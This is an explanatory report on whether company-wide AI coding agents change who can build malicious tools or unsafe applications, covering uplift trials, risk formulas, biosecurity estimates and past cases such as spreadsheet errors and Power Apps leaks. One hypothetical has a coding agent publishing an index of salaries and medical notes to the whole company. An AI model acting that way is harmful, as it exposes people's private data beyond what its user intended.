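# Does giving the whole workforce AI prototyping tools change who can build hazardous systems?

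## What AI prototyping is and who now has it

AI prototyping means producing working software, or a design, by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language. A payroll clerk who has never written a program can ask for a form for holiday requests and a page where managers approve them, and may have both running the same day. An employee outside the software department who builds applications for work is called a citizen developer, and as employers give AI tools to all their staff, almost any employee could become one. Whether this changes who can build something harmful depends partly on how much the tools still leave for a person to do, and partly on what counts as building something harmful.

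In *You Don't Have To Be a Developer To Benefit From Vibe Coding*, Patterson (2026), a sales engineer at the American telecoms company Verizon, describes building a tool that helps customers picture the company's business communications platform. He had last written code in 2014, but after taking some AI courses that Verizon offers to every employee, he built the tool in less than a week.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a way of programming in which one accepts whatever the AI writes and can "forget that the code even exists". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), defines it as building software with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) without reviewing the code. He considers it ordinary software development if the person reads the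 code, tests it and can explain it. Others now use the term more broadly. Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, apply it to any development in which natural language is the main interface, and *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, describes a spectrum from almost no checking to structured tests and human review.

Vibe coding in the narrow sense, which is more useful for thinking about harm, means building software with AI without reading or understanding the code. Another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), explains that the builder checks the result by watching whether it runs as expected. Karpathy, an expert, chose to work this way, but the payroll clerk has no alternative.

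### From a request to a running application

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code by itself over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The agent first assembles a text prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder it is working in. It sends this prompt to a language model. If the model replies with a message to the user, the turn ends. Otherwise the reply is a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in the folder. The agent runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the user gets a reply.

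The loop matters because it lets the model attempt to repair failures. When a command fails, the error message goes into the next prompt like any other result. In early 2025, Karpathy was still pasting error messages in by hand.

A chatbot that only suggests code leaves the user to save it in the right place, install whatever it depends on, run it and recognise any errors. Little of this is programming, but someone who has never done it can easily get stuck. A no-code platform, a service for building applications from menus and visual blocks, removes that work by running the application itself. The user still has to think through the logic, such as what a holiday request contains and what happens if the manager is away, and can build only what the blocks allow. With a coding agent, the user mostly has to say what they want and judge whether the agent has produced it. The categories overlap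 in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and business-school economists, found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used an external tool, as did 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, its chatbot.

Saying what is wanted takes some skill. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The company used an AI model to rate each user's expertise at the task and to judge whether there was hard evidence that the session had succeeded, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions with novices met that standard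 15% of the time, and sessions with users of intermediate or higher expertise met it 28–33% of the time. Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who has never used a programming language but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

Working in software made much less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The small gap suggests that programming skill is not the main barrier, but these people had sought out a coding agent and found a use for it. An employee who receives the same tool in a company-wide rollout may do worse. Willison, a software engineer with 25 years of experience, thinks his conversations with agents would be "moon language" to most people.

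### Who uses these tools at work

Roughly half of American workers now use AI in their jobs, though the exact share depends on the survey question. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, published by the polling company Gallup, puts it at 52% in the second quarter of 2026. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed respondents were using generative AI for work in May, based on the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a figure of 38% from a February survey that asked specifically about using chatbots for tasks at work. The share in Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* is of a smaller group than Gallup's, because it excludes employed people who do not use AI at all.

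Most of this use is light and doesn't involve building anything. The Adoption Tracker estimates that generative AI took up 6.3% of all working hours in May. In Gallup's survey, the leading uses were writing and research. Only 16% of AI users named coding assistance, or about one in twelve American workers, including professional programmers.

Coding agents are even rarer outside software departments, though their use is growing fast. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), drawing on the OpenAI data, reported that among people at outside organisations who used either ChatGPT or Codex, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026. Among individual account holders, the share was below 1%. Johnston and colleagues also found that Codex produced 26.8% of the AI output of the average engineer at an outside organisation, and 1.9% for the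 average user in a legal team. Yet Codex produced 17.6% of the legal teams' combined AI output, so a few lawyers must be using it heavily while most of their colleagues do not use it.

The same study found faster growth among "non-developers" than among developers, but Johnston and colleagues sorted people by what they asked Codex to do. A salesperson who mostly builds applications would count as a developer, and one who mostly edits documents would not. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of growth in citizen developers than it appears. Anthropic comes closer to counting them because it told its classifier to ignore the act of coding when inferring a user's occupation. The classifier could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance, and the fastest growth outside software was in management, sales and legal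 work.

OpenAI's own offices are an extreme example of how quickly the remaining gap could close. Its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026, but it produced about 20% of their AI output by early April and about 75% within another month. These employees pay nothing for usage and had training sessions and coworkers to learn from, and Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not representative.

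Other employers are at an earlier stage. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that about two in ten organisations were scaling up coding agents. Thirty-two per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build it in-house with such tools. The survey does not separate software departments from everyone else. *34% of people shipping software using AI tools* (Gillespie, 2026) reports on a poll for Zapier, a company that sells software for connecting applications. The respondents were 818 American workers who had built or deployed a tool for work with AI in the past year, and 34% of them had neither studied programming at college nor worked as a developer. Because the poll covered only these workers, it does not show what share of the whole workforce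 builds such tools.

### Malicious tools and unsafe applications

A malicious tool is a system whose maker intends it to cause harm. An unsafe application unintentionally harms or exposes people because its maker built it badly.

An office worker with a grudge could ask a coding agent for a petty but malicious tool, such as a program that books every meeting room for the next month so that a rival team has nowhere to meet. A colleague might build an unsafe application without realising it, such as a lunch order form that asks about allergies and lets anyone with the link read everyone's answers.

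Who can build a hazardous system depends on the kind of hazard. The room-booking program does harm only if it works, so its maker needs a motive and enough competence, from whatever source, to get it working. A clumsier maker does less damage. The lunch form is hazardous because its maker was clumsy, and no malicious motive is needed. If malicious programs have been rare because few people are spiteful, tools that let many more people build could multiply leaky lunch forms while malicious programs stayed as rare as before. Leaky forms could instead become rarer and malicious programs more common if AI improved enough to secure every form by default and helped spiteful people as readily as anyone else.

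The adoption figures bear mainly on unsafe applications, because each new builder adds another chance of a mistake. How much a mistake matters depends on who uses the result. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) distinguishes bugs that hurt only the tool's maker from bugs that also hurt others, and calls vibe coding for other people "grossly irresponsible". By then he had stopped reviewing every line of his agents' code himself, even in production systems, and felt guilty about it. In Zapier's survey, 56% of the builders without a programming background had made something for customers or the public. Anthropic's success rates don't show that such tools are safe, because a lunch form can collect orders as its maker intended and still leak people's allergies.

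### Uplift, and how a trial measures it

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with AI and what the same person can do with only the other resources available, such as search engines, manuals, older software or a helpful colleague. The worker with the grudge could have booked all those rooms by hand in an afternoon, so the uplift is small even though the AI wrote the entire program.

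Organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of research standards, notes that the UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful tasks by bad actors, while the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance. The guidelines prefer the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. That objection is fair, since AI access can leave people no better off, or worse off. Uplift in the sense above can be zero or negative.

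A person can make a first attempt at a task with AI or without it, but not both, so a randomised trial compares two groups assigned by chance. One group gets AI access, and the control group works with whatever else the study permits. Random assignment tends to spread talent, experience and motivation evenly across the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. Anthropic's comparison of occupations did not assign people at random. It also had no group working without Claude, so it cannot measure uplift.

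Researchers can report the result as a percentage-point difference or a risk ratio. Suppose 100 people try a task with AI and 100 without, and 30 of the first group and 20 of the second succeed. The difference is 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is 30% / 20% = 1.5, so success was 1.5 times as common with AI. ("Risk" here means the chance of the outcome, good or bad.) A ratio alone can mislead when the outcome is rare. If two people in a thousand succeed with AI and one in a thousand without, the risk ratio is 2, but the difference is 0.1 percentage points.

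With only 100 people in each group, luck could account for a good part of that 10-point gap. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses this uncertainty, runs from about −2 to +22 points. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the trial is compatible with no effect, but it is equally compatible with a gain of 20 points. "No significant difference" in a small trial is therefore poor evidence that AI makes no difference. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 6 and 14 points. For a risk ratio, a value of 1 means no effect.

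Zapier's survey has a margin of error of about ±4 points for all 818 respondents, but its finding about builders without a programming background rests on roughly 280 people, which puts the margin closer to ±6. These margins don't account for error from surveying an unrepresentative group.

In trials of AI access, people in the control group may use AI anyway, which usually makes its effect look smaller than it is. People in the AI group may ignore the tool, and many trials count them regardless, which is called an intent-to-treat analysis. This helps an employer who wants to know what happens if everyone receives the tool, but is less useful to someone worried about the few people who would use it fully. Developers also replace their models within months, so a trial's result strictly applies to a system that may be out of date by the time anyone reads about it.

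## What a person needs in order to build something harmful

Suppose a warehouse clerk loses a promotion to a rival and decides to wipe the company's stock records. The clerk needs a tool that can do the damage, such as a program that deletes files. The clerk also needs explicit knowledge, which is anything that can be written down, such as where the records are and how often the company backs them up. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice and that written instructions don't convey. It matters most in laboratories, but experienced system administrators have it too, and can tell when a command is taking suspiciously long. The clerk also needs an account with permission to delete the records, whereas someone making a poison would need materials. All of this takes time, and the clerk has to keep trying after the first attempts fail and stay angry enough to go through with it.

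A person must meet all of these requirements to build something harmful. AI prototyping supplies the tool and much of the explicit knowledge, and it saves time, but it doesn't give the clerk permission to delete anything.

A tool that saves time may let more people finish a harmful project, even if it teaches them nothing. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated how long lone attackers would keep trying to make a virus that could start an epidemic. He used past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, and checked the result against figures on dieting and gym membership. He concluded that the number still trying roughly halves each time the time spent doubles. Of those who put in a month's work, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. The evidence is thin, and his range for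 the one-year figure runs from 2% to almost a third. If the pattern holds, a tool that halves the length of a project doubles the number of people who last to the end.

### Counting the people who succeed

Multiplying three numbers gives a rough estimate of how many people will manage to cause deliberate harm:

expected number of successful actors = population × share with intent × probability of success given intent

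The last term covers every requirement in the chain except intent.

In an invented example, 100 of 10 million employees want to do serious damage. Without AI, 1% of them would succeed, so the expected number who succeed is 1. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, that number rises to 1.4. If AI instead adds 18 percentage points to the success rate, the rate becomes 19% and the expected number rises to 19.

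An expected number is an average, so an expected 1 does not mean that exactly one person succeeds. If the 100 people succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% without AI, 76% after the 1.4-fold rise, and practically 100% after the 18-point rise.

A trial in which success rises from 20% to 38% shows both a gain of 18 points and a 1.9-fold gain. For the 100 malicious employees, adding 18 points gives 19 successful actors, while multiplying by 1.9 gives 1.9, a ten-fold difference. Anyone who applies a trial result to the real world has to choose between these methods. The trial can't show which to use, because its participants were given a workspace, materials and a task, and the malicious employees may have none of these.

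The 1.4-fold rise in the invented example is close to a real estimate. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a 2025 laboratory trial estimated the effect of AI on a typical task at 1.42-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. In the example, that range would mean 0.7 to 2.6 successful actors.

### The binding constraint

The success rate in the example would be 1% if 80% of the malicious employees could get suitable software, 50% knew enough to use it, and 2.5% had an account that reached the target, assuming these are independent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 1%). Giving everyone the software would raise the rate to 1.25% and the expected number of successful actors from 1 to 1.25. Giving everyone the knowledge as well would raise the expected number to 2.5. If everyone had an account instead, with software and knowledge at their original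 rates, the expected number would be 40.

A binding constraint is a missing requirement that stops people from building something harmful, so removing it changes the outcome. Supplying a requirement enables a person to build something harmful only if they already have all the others. Across a population, supplying it usually has a small effect, because a few people will have lacked only that requirement.

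Treating account access, software and knowledge as independent is a strong assumption. In a real company, the people with powerful accounts are mostly administrators, who already have the software and the knowledge. If all of the 2.5% with powerful accounts already had both, the success rate would already be 2.5%, and an AI tool that gave everyone software and knowledge would not raise it.

Experts on biological weapons seem to expect gains in laboratory skill to raise the risk of harm by a smaller proportion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting to imagine a trial in which AI raised novices' success at laboratory tasks from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to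 0.7%, so a five-fold gain in skill only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. This may be partly because "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with how well malicious novices perform.

There may also be no single constraint. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no one technical step blocks every attempt at starting an epidemic, and compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one barrier raises the risk somewhat, and removing several multiplies it. Even a small advantage at every step may not visibly increase the number of finished projects. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the group with AI did better at 16 of 17 steps but showed no significant advantage in completing the core tasks.

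The step that limits an attacker can also change as AI improves. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, models ransomware attacks on small businesses using estimates from nine cybersecurity experts. In the model, attackers without AI were more likely to fail at gaining higher permissions on a computer they had entered than at moving on to other computers in the network. With the best AI of late 2025, they were more likely to fail at moving on to other computers. A company that had put all its effort into protecting permissions would then have been defending the wrong step. But the model assumes that defences stay the same while attackers improve, so it probably overstates how much attackers gain.

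### Is the constraint ability or motive?

Better tools will change little if most malicious people already have the means. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity practitioners, many of whom attributed the rarity of biological attacks partly to a lack of motive. A virus is hard to aim, hard to time and likely to reach the attacker's own side, so someone who wants to hurt people will nearly always do better with a gun or a bomb. AI also makes attacks with guns and bombs easier to plan, so it does little to make a virus the better choice.

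*How I think about catastrophic biological risk* takes the view that attacks have been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. The historical record can't easily show whether attacks have been rare for that reason or because few people wanted to carry them out. When something is very hard, few people try it, and from outside that looks the same as few people wanting to.

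Counting the people who can already build something harmful doesn't settle the question either. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND began with about 100,000 academic staff and doctoral students and ended with 6,000 to 10,000, before adding anyone from industry. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute began with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He assumed that one in ten had the practical know-how, one in ten of those had the equipment, and one in a hundred of those could work unsupervised for long enough, which left 40 to 70. The two disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person using the lab at night. Because such estimates multiply several fractions together, these disagreements produced answers more than a hundredfold apart.

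### What the example leaves out

The invented example counts everyone who succeeds equally, though one person might wipe a shared calendar and another a hospital's patient records. If AI mostly helps people do minor damage, the count could rise steeply with little increase in total harm. SaferAI's model therefore multiplies the number of successful attacks by the damage each one does. It also separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes, because AI could increase the attempts per attacker without changing the number of attackers.

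The example also assumes that people at every skill level are equally likely to want to do harm. Righetti instead assumed that, among people able to make a virus, about 0.3 in a million of those with a laboratory biology PhD would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million of those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.01 in a million of everyone else. On these figures, intent is thirty times as common in the most trained group as in the least. The figures are guesses, but it is plausible that intent rises with training for this weapon, since someone who has worked with viruses for years is more likely to think of using one.

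Ability may also affect intent. If wiping the stock records takes an afternoon instead of a month, people who would otherwise only have complained may do it. A commenter on SaferAI's post similarly objected that the number of attacks could skyrocket under some conditions, which a model that multiplies separate estimates would miss.

### Schneier's argument about skill and ability

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks AI will greatly increase the number of people who can do harm. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026; first published in *The Guardian*), he distinguishes skill, roughly what a person has learned to do, from ability, what a person can get done by any means. He argues that the two were the same for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee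 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They were partly boasting, but they understood the systems they were talking about. The "script kiddies" who ran other people's attack tools did not, and as those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew.

His next premise is that AI widens this gap. Most current AI systems can carry out cyberattacks with very little direction. Skilled users get better results from them, but using them no longer requires skill.

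Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where explosives would bring a bridge down, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. Schneier attributes this to their long training, which "also instills a moral and ethical code". New attackers who get the same ability from a machine skip that training and have no professional rules that might restrain them.

Schneier's claim that training makes people more ethical is the weakest part of his argument. If one person in a million is murderous, murderous doctors will be rare whether or not medical school improves anyone's character, because there aren't many doctors. To show that training matters, he would have to compare the rate among doctors with the rate among everyone else, and he doesn't. A reader commenting on the essay suggested that training screens people instead, because it takes so long that impulsive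 people drop out and teachers fail students who seem dangerous. If so, Schneier's conclusion would hold even if the ethics lessons do nothing, because a person using AI also avoids that screening.

Schneier's last premise is that nobody can close the gap by controlling the models. Companies can build in refusals and report suspicious users, but open-weight models run on people's own computers, where there is no company to do either. He calls these smaller models "just as good" as the leading ones, while *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* reports that open models usually lag slightly behind. A lag would only delay the problem he describes, so it doesn't refute his argument. He also argues that developers can't remove the dangerous knowledge, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to attack. He concludes that people with AI will do more wonderful and more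 horrible things, and that the best response is to use AI for defence.

In the formula, nearly all of this concerns the probability of success. The case is fairly strong for attacks on computers, since anyone with an internet connection can reach many targets, but much weaker for bombs and pathogens. A person who knows where to put explosives still has to obtain them. Another commenter on Schneier on Security pointed out that good advice on poisoning has been in libraries for years, and most people can't get "from page to poisoning".

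A third commenter objected that a huge increase in unskilled attackers might not matter, since a defence that stops one of them stops them all. This is a problem for the invented example. If all 100 malicious employees use the same AI model against the same kind of defence, a 1% success rate could mean a 99% chance that nobody succeeds and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected number of successes is still 1, but a security team would prepare for this quite differently than for 100 independent attempts.

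### Why trained people may matter more

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater biological threat comes from the many people with few resources or the few with a lot. They modelled an attack as a series of steps, all of which an actor must pass, and made two main assumptions. The first is that an actor's chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle, and is close to certainty for strong ones. The second is that power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors are extremely common and strong ones extremely rare.

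One study found that if an attack occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on who can carry out the attack.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the number of steps matters so much. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. The expected number of successes in each group is the chance per step raised to the power of the number of steps, multiplied by the number of actors.

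| Steps | Successes among 10,000 weak actors | Successes among 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Each extra step eliminates nine-tenths of the weak actors' successes but only a tenth of the strong actors'. AI could help the weak actors by improving their chances at every step or by removing steps, as when a coding agent carries out most of a task itself. Doubling their chances from 10% to 20% at each of five steps would multiply their successes by 2⁵, or 32. But if AI helps with only one of the five steps, even raising the chance of success at that step from 10% to 100% gives the weak actors just one expected success, compared with 5.9 for the strong actors.

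Sandberg and Nelson do not really contradict Schneier, because he considers attacks with few hard steps left, while their model favours strong actors when many hard steps are left. Their model treats power as a single quantity and the steps as independent, and it can't show how many steps a given attack involves.

A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* used a quick calculation to argue for worrying about novices. If one person in a million wants to kill millions, then 300 million Americans include 300 such people, while 200,000 biology PhDs include 0.2. On these numbers, novices are the greater threat unless a PhD is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. Where novices have almost no chance of success, a PhD's advantage could be that large.

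The essay's author replied that trained people benefit from AI first, because they know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. By the time a trial detects a benefit to novices, people with partial training may have been using AI to get past their own obstacles for years. The author also pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and that a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Two cases can't establish a rate, but the point about partial training follows from the chain of requirements, because someone who lacks one requirement gains far more from AI than someone who lacks four.

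Righetti's estimates show how AI could shift the balance towards people with less training. If his figures for each group's size, laboratory success rate and intent are multiplied, leaving out the chance of being caught, people with laboratory biology PhDs make up slightly over half of the expected total. He then imagined future AI that raises the laboratory success rate from 20% to 40% for these PhDs, from 1% to 11% for people with science and engineering bachelor's degrees, and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. The PhDs' share falls to about a tenth if intent also doubles in the two less trained groups, as he assumed, and to about a sixth if it doesn't. They become a small minority even though their own success rate doubles, because there are so few of them.

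Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks that AI tools cannot change who can build the worst biological threats, because one step is vastly harder than the others. A new organism's spread depends mostly on the environment it enters, so its maker would have to test it under realistic conditions. Such testing is slow and expensive, and no amount of computing can replace the missing data. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones. This figure is his own judgement, but if it is even roughly right, helping novices with the earlier steps barely improves their chances of success. His argument covers only new organisms that spread by themselves, not weapons that kill fewer people.

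Cassidy Nelson, who helped develop the 2020 model, is worried about those smaller weapons. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies and their advisers focus on the lone terrorist with a virus and pay too little attention to states, organised groups, and chemical and explosive attacks.

### Danger without intent

Suppose an employee, out of curiosity, asks a coding agent to find out how many of the company's shared folders are open to everyone. The agent builds a searchable index of everything it can open, including salary lists and medical notes, and puts it on a page that the whole company can see. Because the employee meant no harm, the number of successful actors in the formula is zero, even though the company now has a dangerous system.

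Classified by intent, this is an unsafe application, though it fits the category awkwardly because it does exactly what its maker asked. The maker's mistake was failing to consider who else might use it. If the angry warehouse clerk finds the page, it may supply the knowledge the clerk lacked. The dangerous application and the intent to cause harm can therefore come from different people.

The number of accidentally dangerous applications is the number of employees multiplied by the share who build something and the probability that what they build is dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in ten of the 10 million employees builds an application and one application in a thousand exposes somebody to harm. That would produce 1,000 unsafe applications, compared with one successful saboteur, although most of them may do far less damage than the saboteur.

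Whether a curious person could build something catastrophic by accident depends on the field. Montague argues that nobody could accidentally create a new organism capable of global harm, however well-resourced their laboratory, because getting it to spread takes deliberate design and long testing. Someone could still accidentally release an existing organism, which is why Parry and colleagues counted laboratory leaks as human-caused outbreaks. Software can be tested simply by running it, which a coding agent does by itself.

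A person can also form the intent to do harm after they already have the tool, the knowledge and the access. For example, the curious employee might look through the index, find a colleague's medical notes and decide to use them for blackmail.

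## Earlier tools that let more people build: spreadsheets, no-code platforms and attack kits

Office workers have used spreadsheets to build their own software since the 1980s. By the 1990s, people who couldn't program were attacking computers with tools others had written. If making systems easier to build leads ordinary people to build hazardous ones, these older tools should already have had that effect.

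### Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet with formulas is a program, though few people who write one think of themselves as programmers. An accountant who sets up a workbook to calculate bonuses is doing what researchers call end-user computing, which means building software for one's own work, often without the software department knowing.

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, pooled 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Each cell in a calculation usually depends on others, so the chance of an error grows with the number of linked cells. If 25 linked cells each have an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.961²⁵, or about 63%. With 100 linked cells it is 98%. Panko also collected intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use, and 94%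 of them contained errors.

Amateurs are not unusually careless. In four large collections of code inspections, professional programmers got between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines wrong, although a line of code and a spreadsheet cell aren't quite equivalent. Experience makes a limited difference. Panko cites research in which error rates stop falling appreciably after about six months of practice, and novices make at most about twice as many errors as experienced workers. The bigger difference is that good software departments have programmers inspect each other's code in teams. Spreadsheet builders rarely check each other's work this way, and every study of their confidence has found that they trust their own work too much.

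Many spreadsheet errors don't affect the results. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations and asked each builder to confirm the suspected errors. Nine spreadsheets had none, and the other 16 had a total of 117. Of those errors, 47 changed no result, but the largest changed one by more than $100 million. The builders had volunteered spreadsheets they understood well, so typical ones may be worse.

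Powell and colleagues also had the impression that people took no more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled doctors and nurses at a medical practice, where a mistake might have given somebody two shifts in a row. A financial firm, by contrast, calculated billions of dollars in tax liabilities on spreadsheets that were hard to understand and prone to error.

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, and the bank's own investigation put part of the blame on a faulty spreadsheet formula, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The spreadsheet estimated how much the portfolio might lose. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) reports that it divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the portfolio look safer than it was. The formula didn't place the trades, and the bank employed people to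 catch such errors. A risk committee approved the model even though, as the magazine CFO reports, the bank was still running it on spreadsheets that an internal review group found "error prone".

Thorne and Collins classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Formula errors, typing slips and mistakes in moving data accounted for 71 of them. Only six involved deliberate manipulation, and in one other, someone used a spreadsheet to attack a computer system.

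The true share of deliberate harm is probably higher than seven in 121. People who commit fraud try to keep it out of the news, and the collection omits Bernie Madoff's $65 billion fraud on the grounds that spreadsheets only helped to sustain it. The count also gives every case equal weight, whatever the size of the loss. A cut-and-paste error cost the power company TransAlta $24 million in 2003, while John Rusnak, a trader at Allfirst bank, used doctored spreadsheets to help hide $691 million in losses.

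Most of the people behind the deliberate cases were insiders. Rusnak falsified records of his own trades, and quality-control workers at the Sellafield nuclear plant in England falsified safety records for fuel they were supposed to be checking. Spreadsheets made this easier, but these people could do it because their employers had already trusted them with the records.

### No-code platforms

No-code platforms let employees build whole applications, including public websites. Letting these "citizen developers" build is reasonable, since people who understand a problem shouldn't have to wait months for the software department to solve it. But a mistake in a public website can expose its data to anyone with a browser.

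UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) describes how an analyst at the security company found a website in May 2021 that let anyone read people's personal information. The site was built with Microsoft Power Apps, a "low-code" platform that needs little programming. UpGuard then searched for similar cases and found more than a thousand openly readable lists across a few hundred sites. It notified 47 organisations, including American Airlines and the state of Indiana, of exposures totalling 38 million records. The exposed data included Covid-19 contact-tracing information and job applicants' Social Security numbers.

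These sites exposed data because of how they were configured, not because anyone broke in. If builders turned on one data-sharing option without also turning on a separate permission setting, which was off by default, the data became public. Microsoft's documentation explained this, but several government bodies missed it even after reviewing the security of their applications. Teams at Microsoft missed it too, and one of the company's sites exposed the details of 332,000 people on its global payroll.

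UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Five days later Microsoft closed the case because the behaviour was "by design". SiliconANGLE's *Misconfigured Microsoft Power Apps applications found to expose 38M records* (2021) reports that Microsoft still made application data private by default in an early August update.

The 38 million exposed items were records, not people, and exposure doesn't mean that anyone stole them. Indiana's exposure covered about 750,000 people, but according to access logs, only UpGuard had downloaded the data. Microsoft said that only a small subset of customers had set up their sites this way (Jercich, *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*). UpGuard doesn't say how many of the builders were citizen developers, and Microsoft's own leaks suggest that expertise offered little protection.

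Spreadsheet builders mostly make different mistakes, but the Power Apps builders made the same mistake hundreds of times because they all started from the same default. Microsoft could protect every new site by changing that default. Training each builder to find the right setting would have taken far longer and worked less well.

### Attack kits and rented attacks

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how computer crime stopped requiring much skill. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into corporate and government networks. As more people came online, beginners started using these tools and became the "script kiddies" of Schneier's essay. Many people who bought attack tools couldn't get them working without help, so from the 2000s sellers increasingly ran the attacks themselves and charged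 for the service.

The best-known novice of the kit period is Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old from the Dutch town of Sneek. In February 2001 he released a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, in an email that promised a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. He had made it with a free worm generator that someone else had written. In *Memories of the Anna Kournikova worm*, the security expert Cluley thinks de Wit's only clever contribution was the choice of bait. But the mayor of Sneek called him "very capable" and suggested a job interview with the town's IT department.

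Nobody knows how much damage the worm did. Lambers (2001), in *Prosecution of Author of "Kournikova" Virus*, says it infected hundreds of thousands of computers, and antivirus companies claimed millions. The Register (2001) reported that many firms shut down their email servers. Yet US investigators could list only 55 incidents and $166,827 in damage, perhaps because companies didn't want to admit they had fallen for it.

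De Wit turned himself in. He told the court that he had wanted to show how naive computer users were, and that he had posted the worm "without thinking". The court still convicted him of intending to cause damage, but sentenced him to only 150 hours of community service because it was a first offence and the damage seemed limited. Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova worm creator loses appeal* (2002) reports that a higher court upheld the conviction. If de Wit was telling the truth, the generator had let someone more thoughtless than malicious make a destructive worm.

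Customers of later attack services could rent an attack instead of making a worm. For a few dollars a month, websites known as "booters" provide denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or an internet connection so that nobody can use it. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, report that booters are responsible for hundreds of thousands of attacks a year. Most are too weak to take down a major site, but they can knock out a home connection or an unprotected server.

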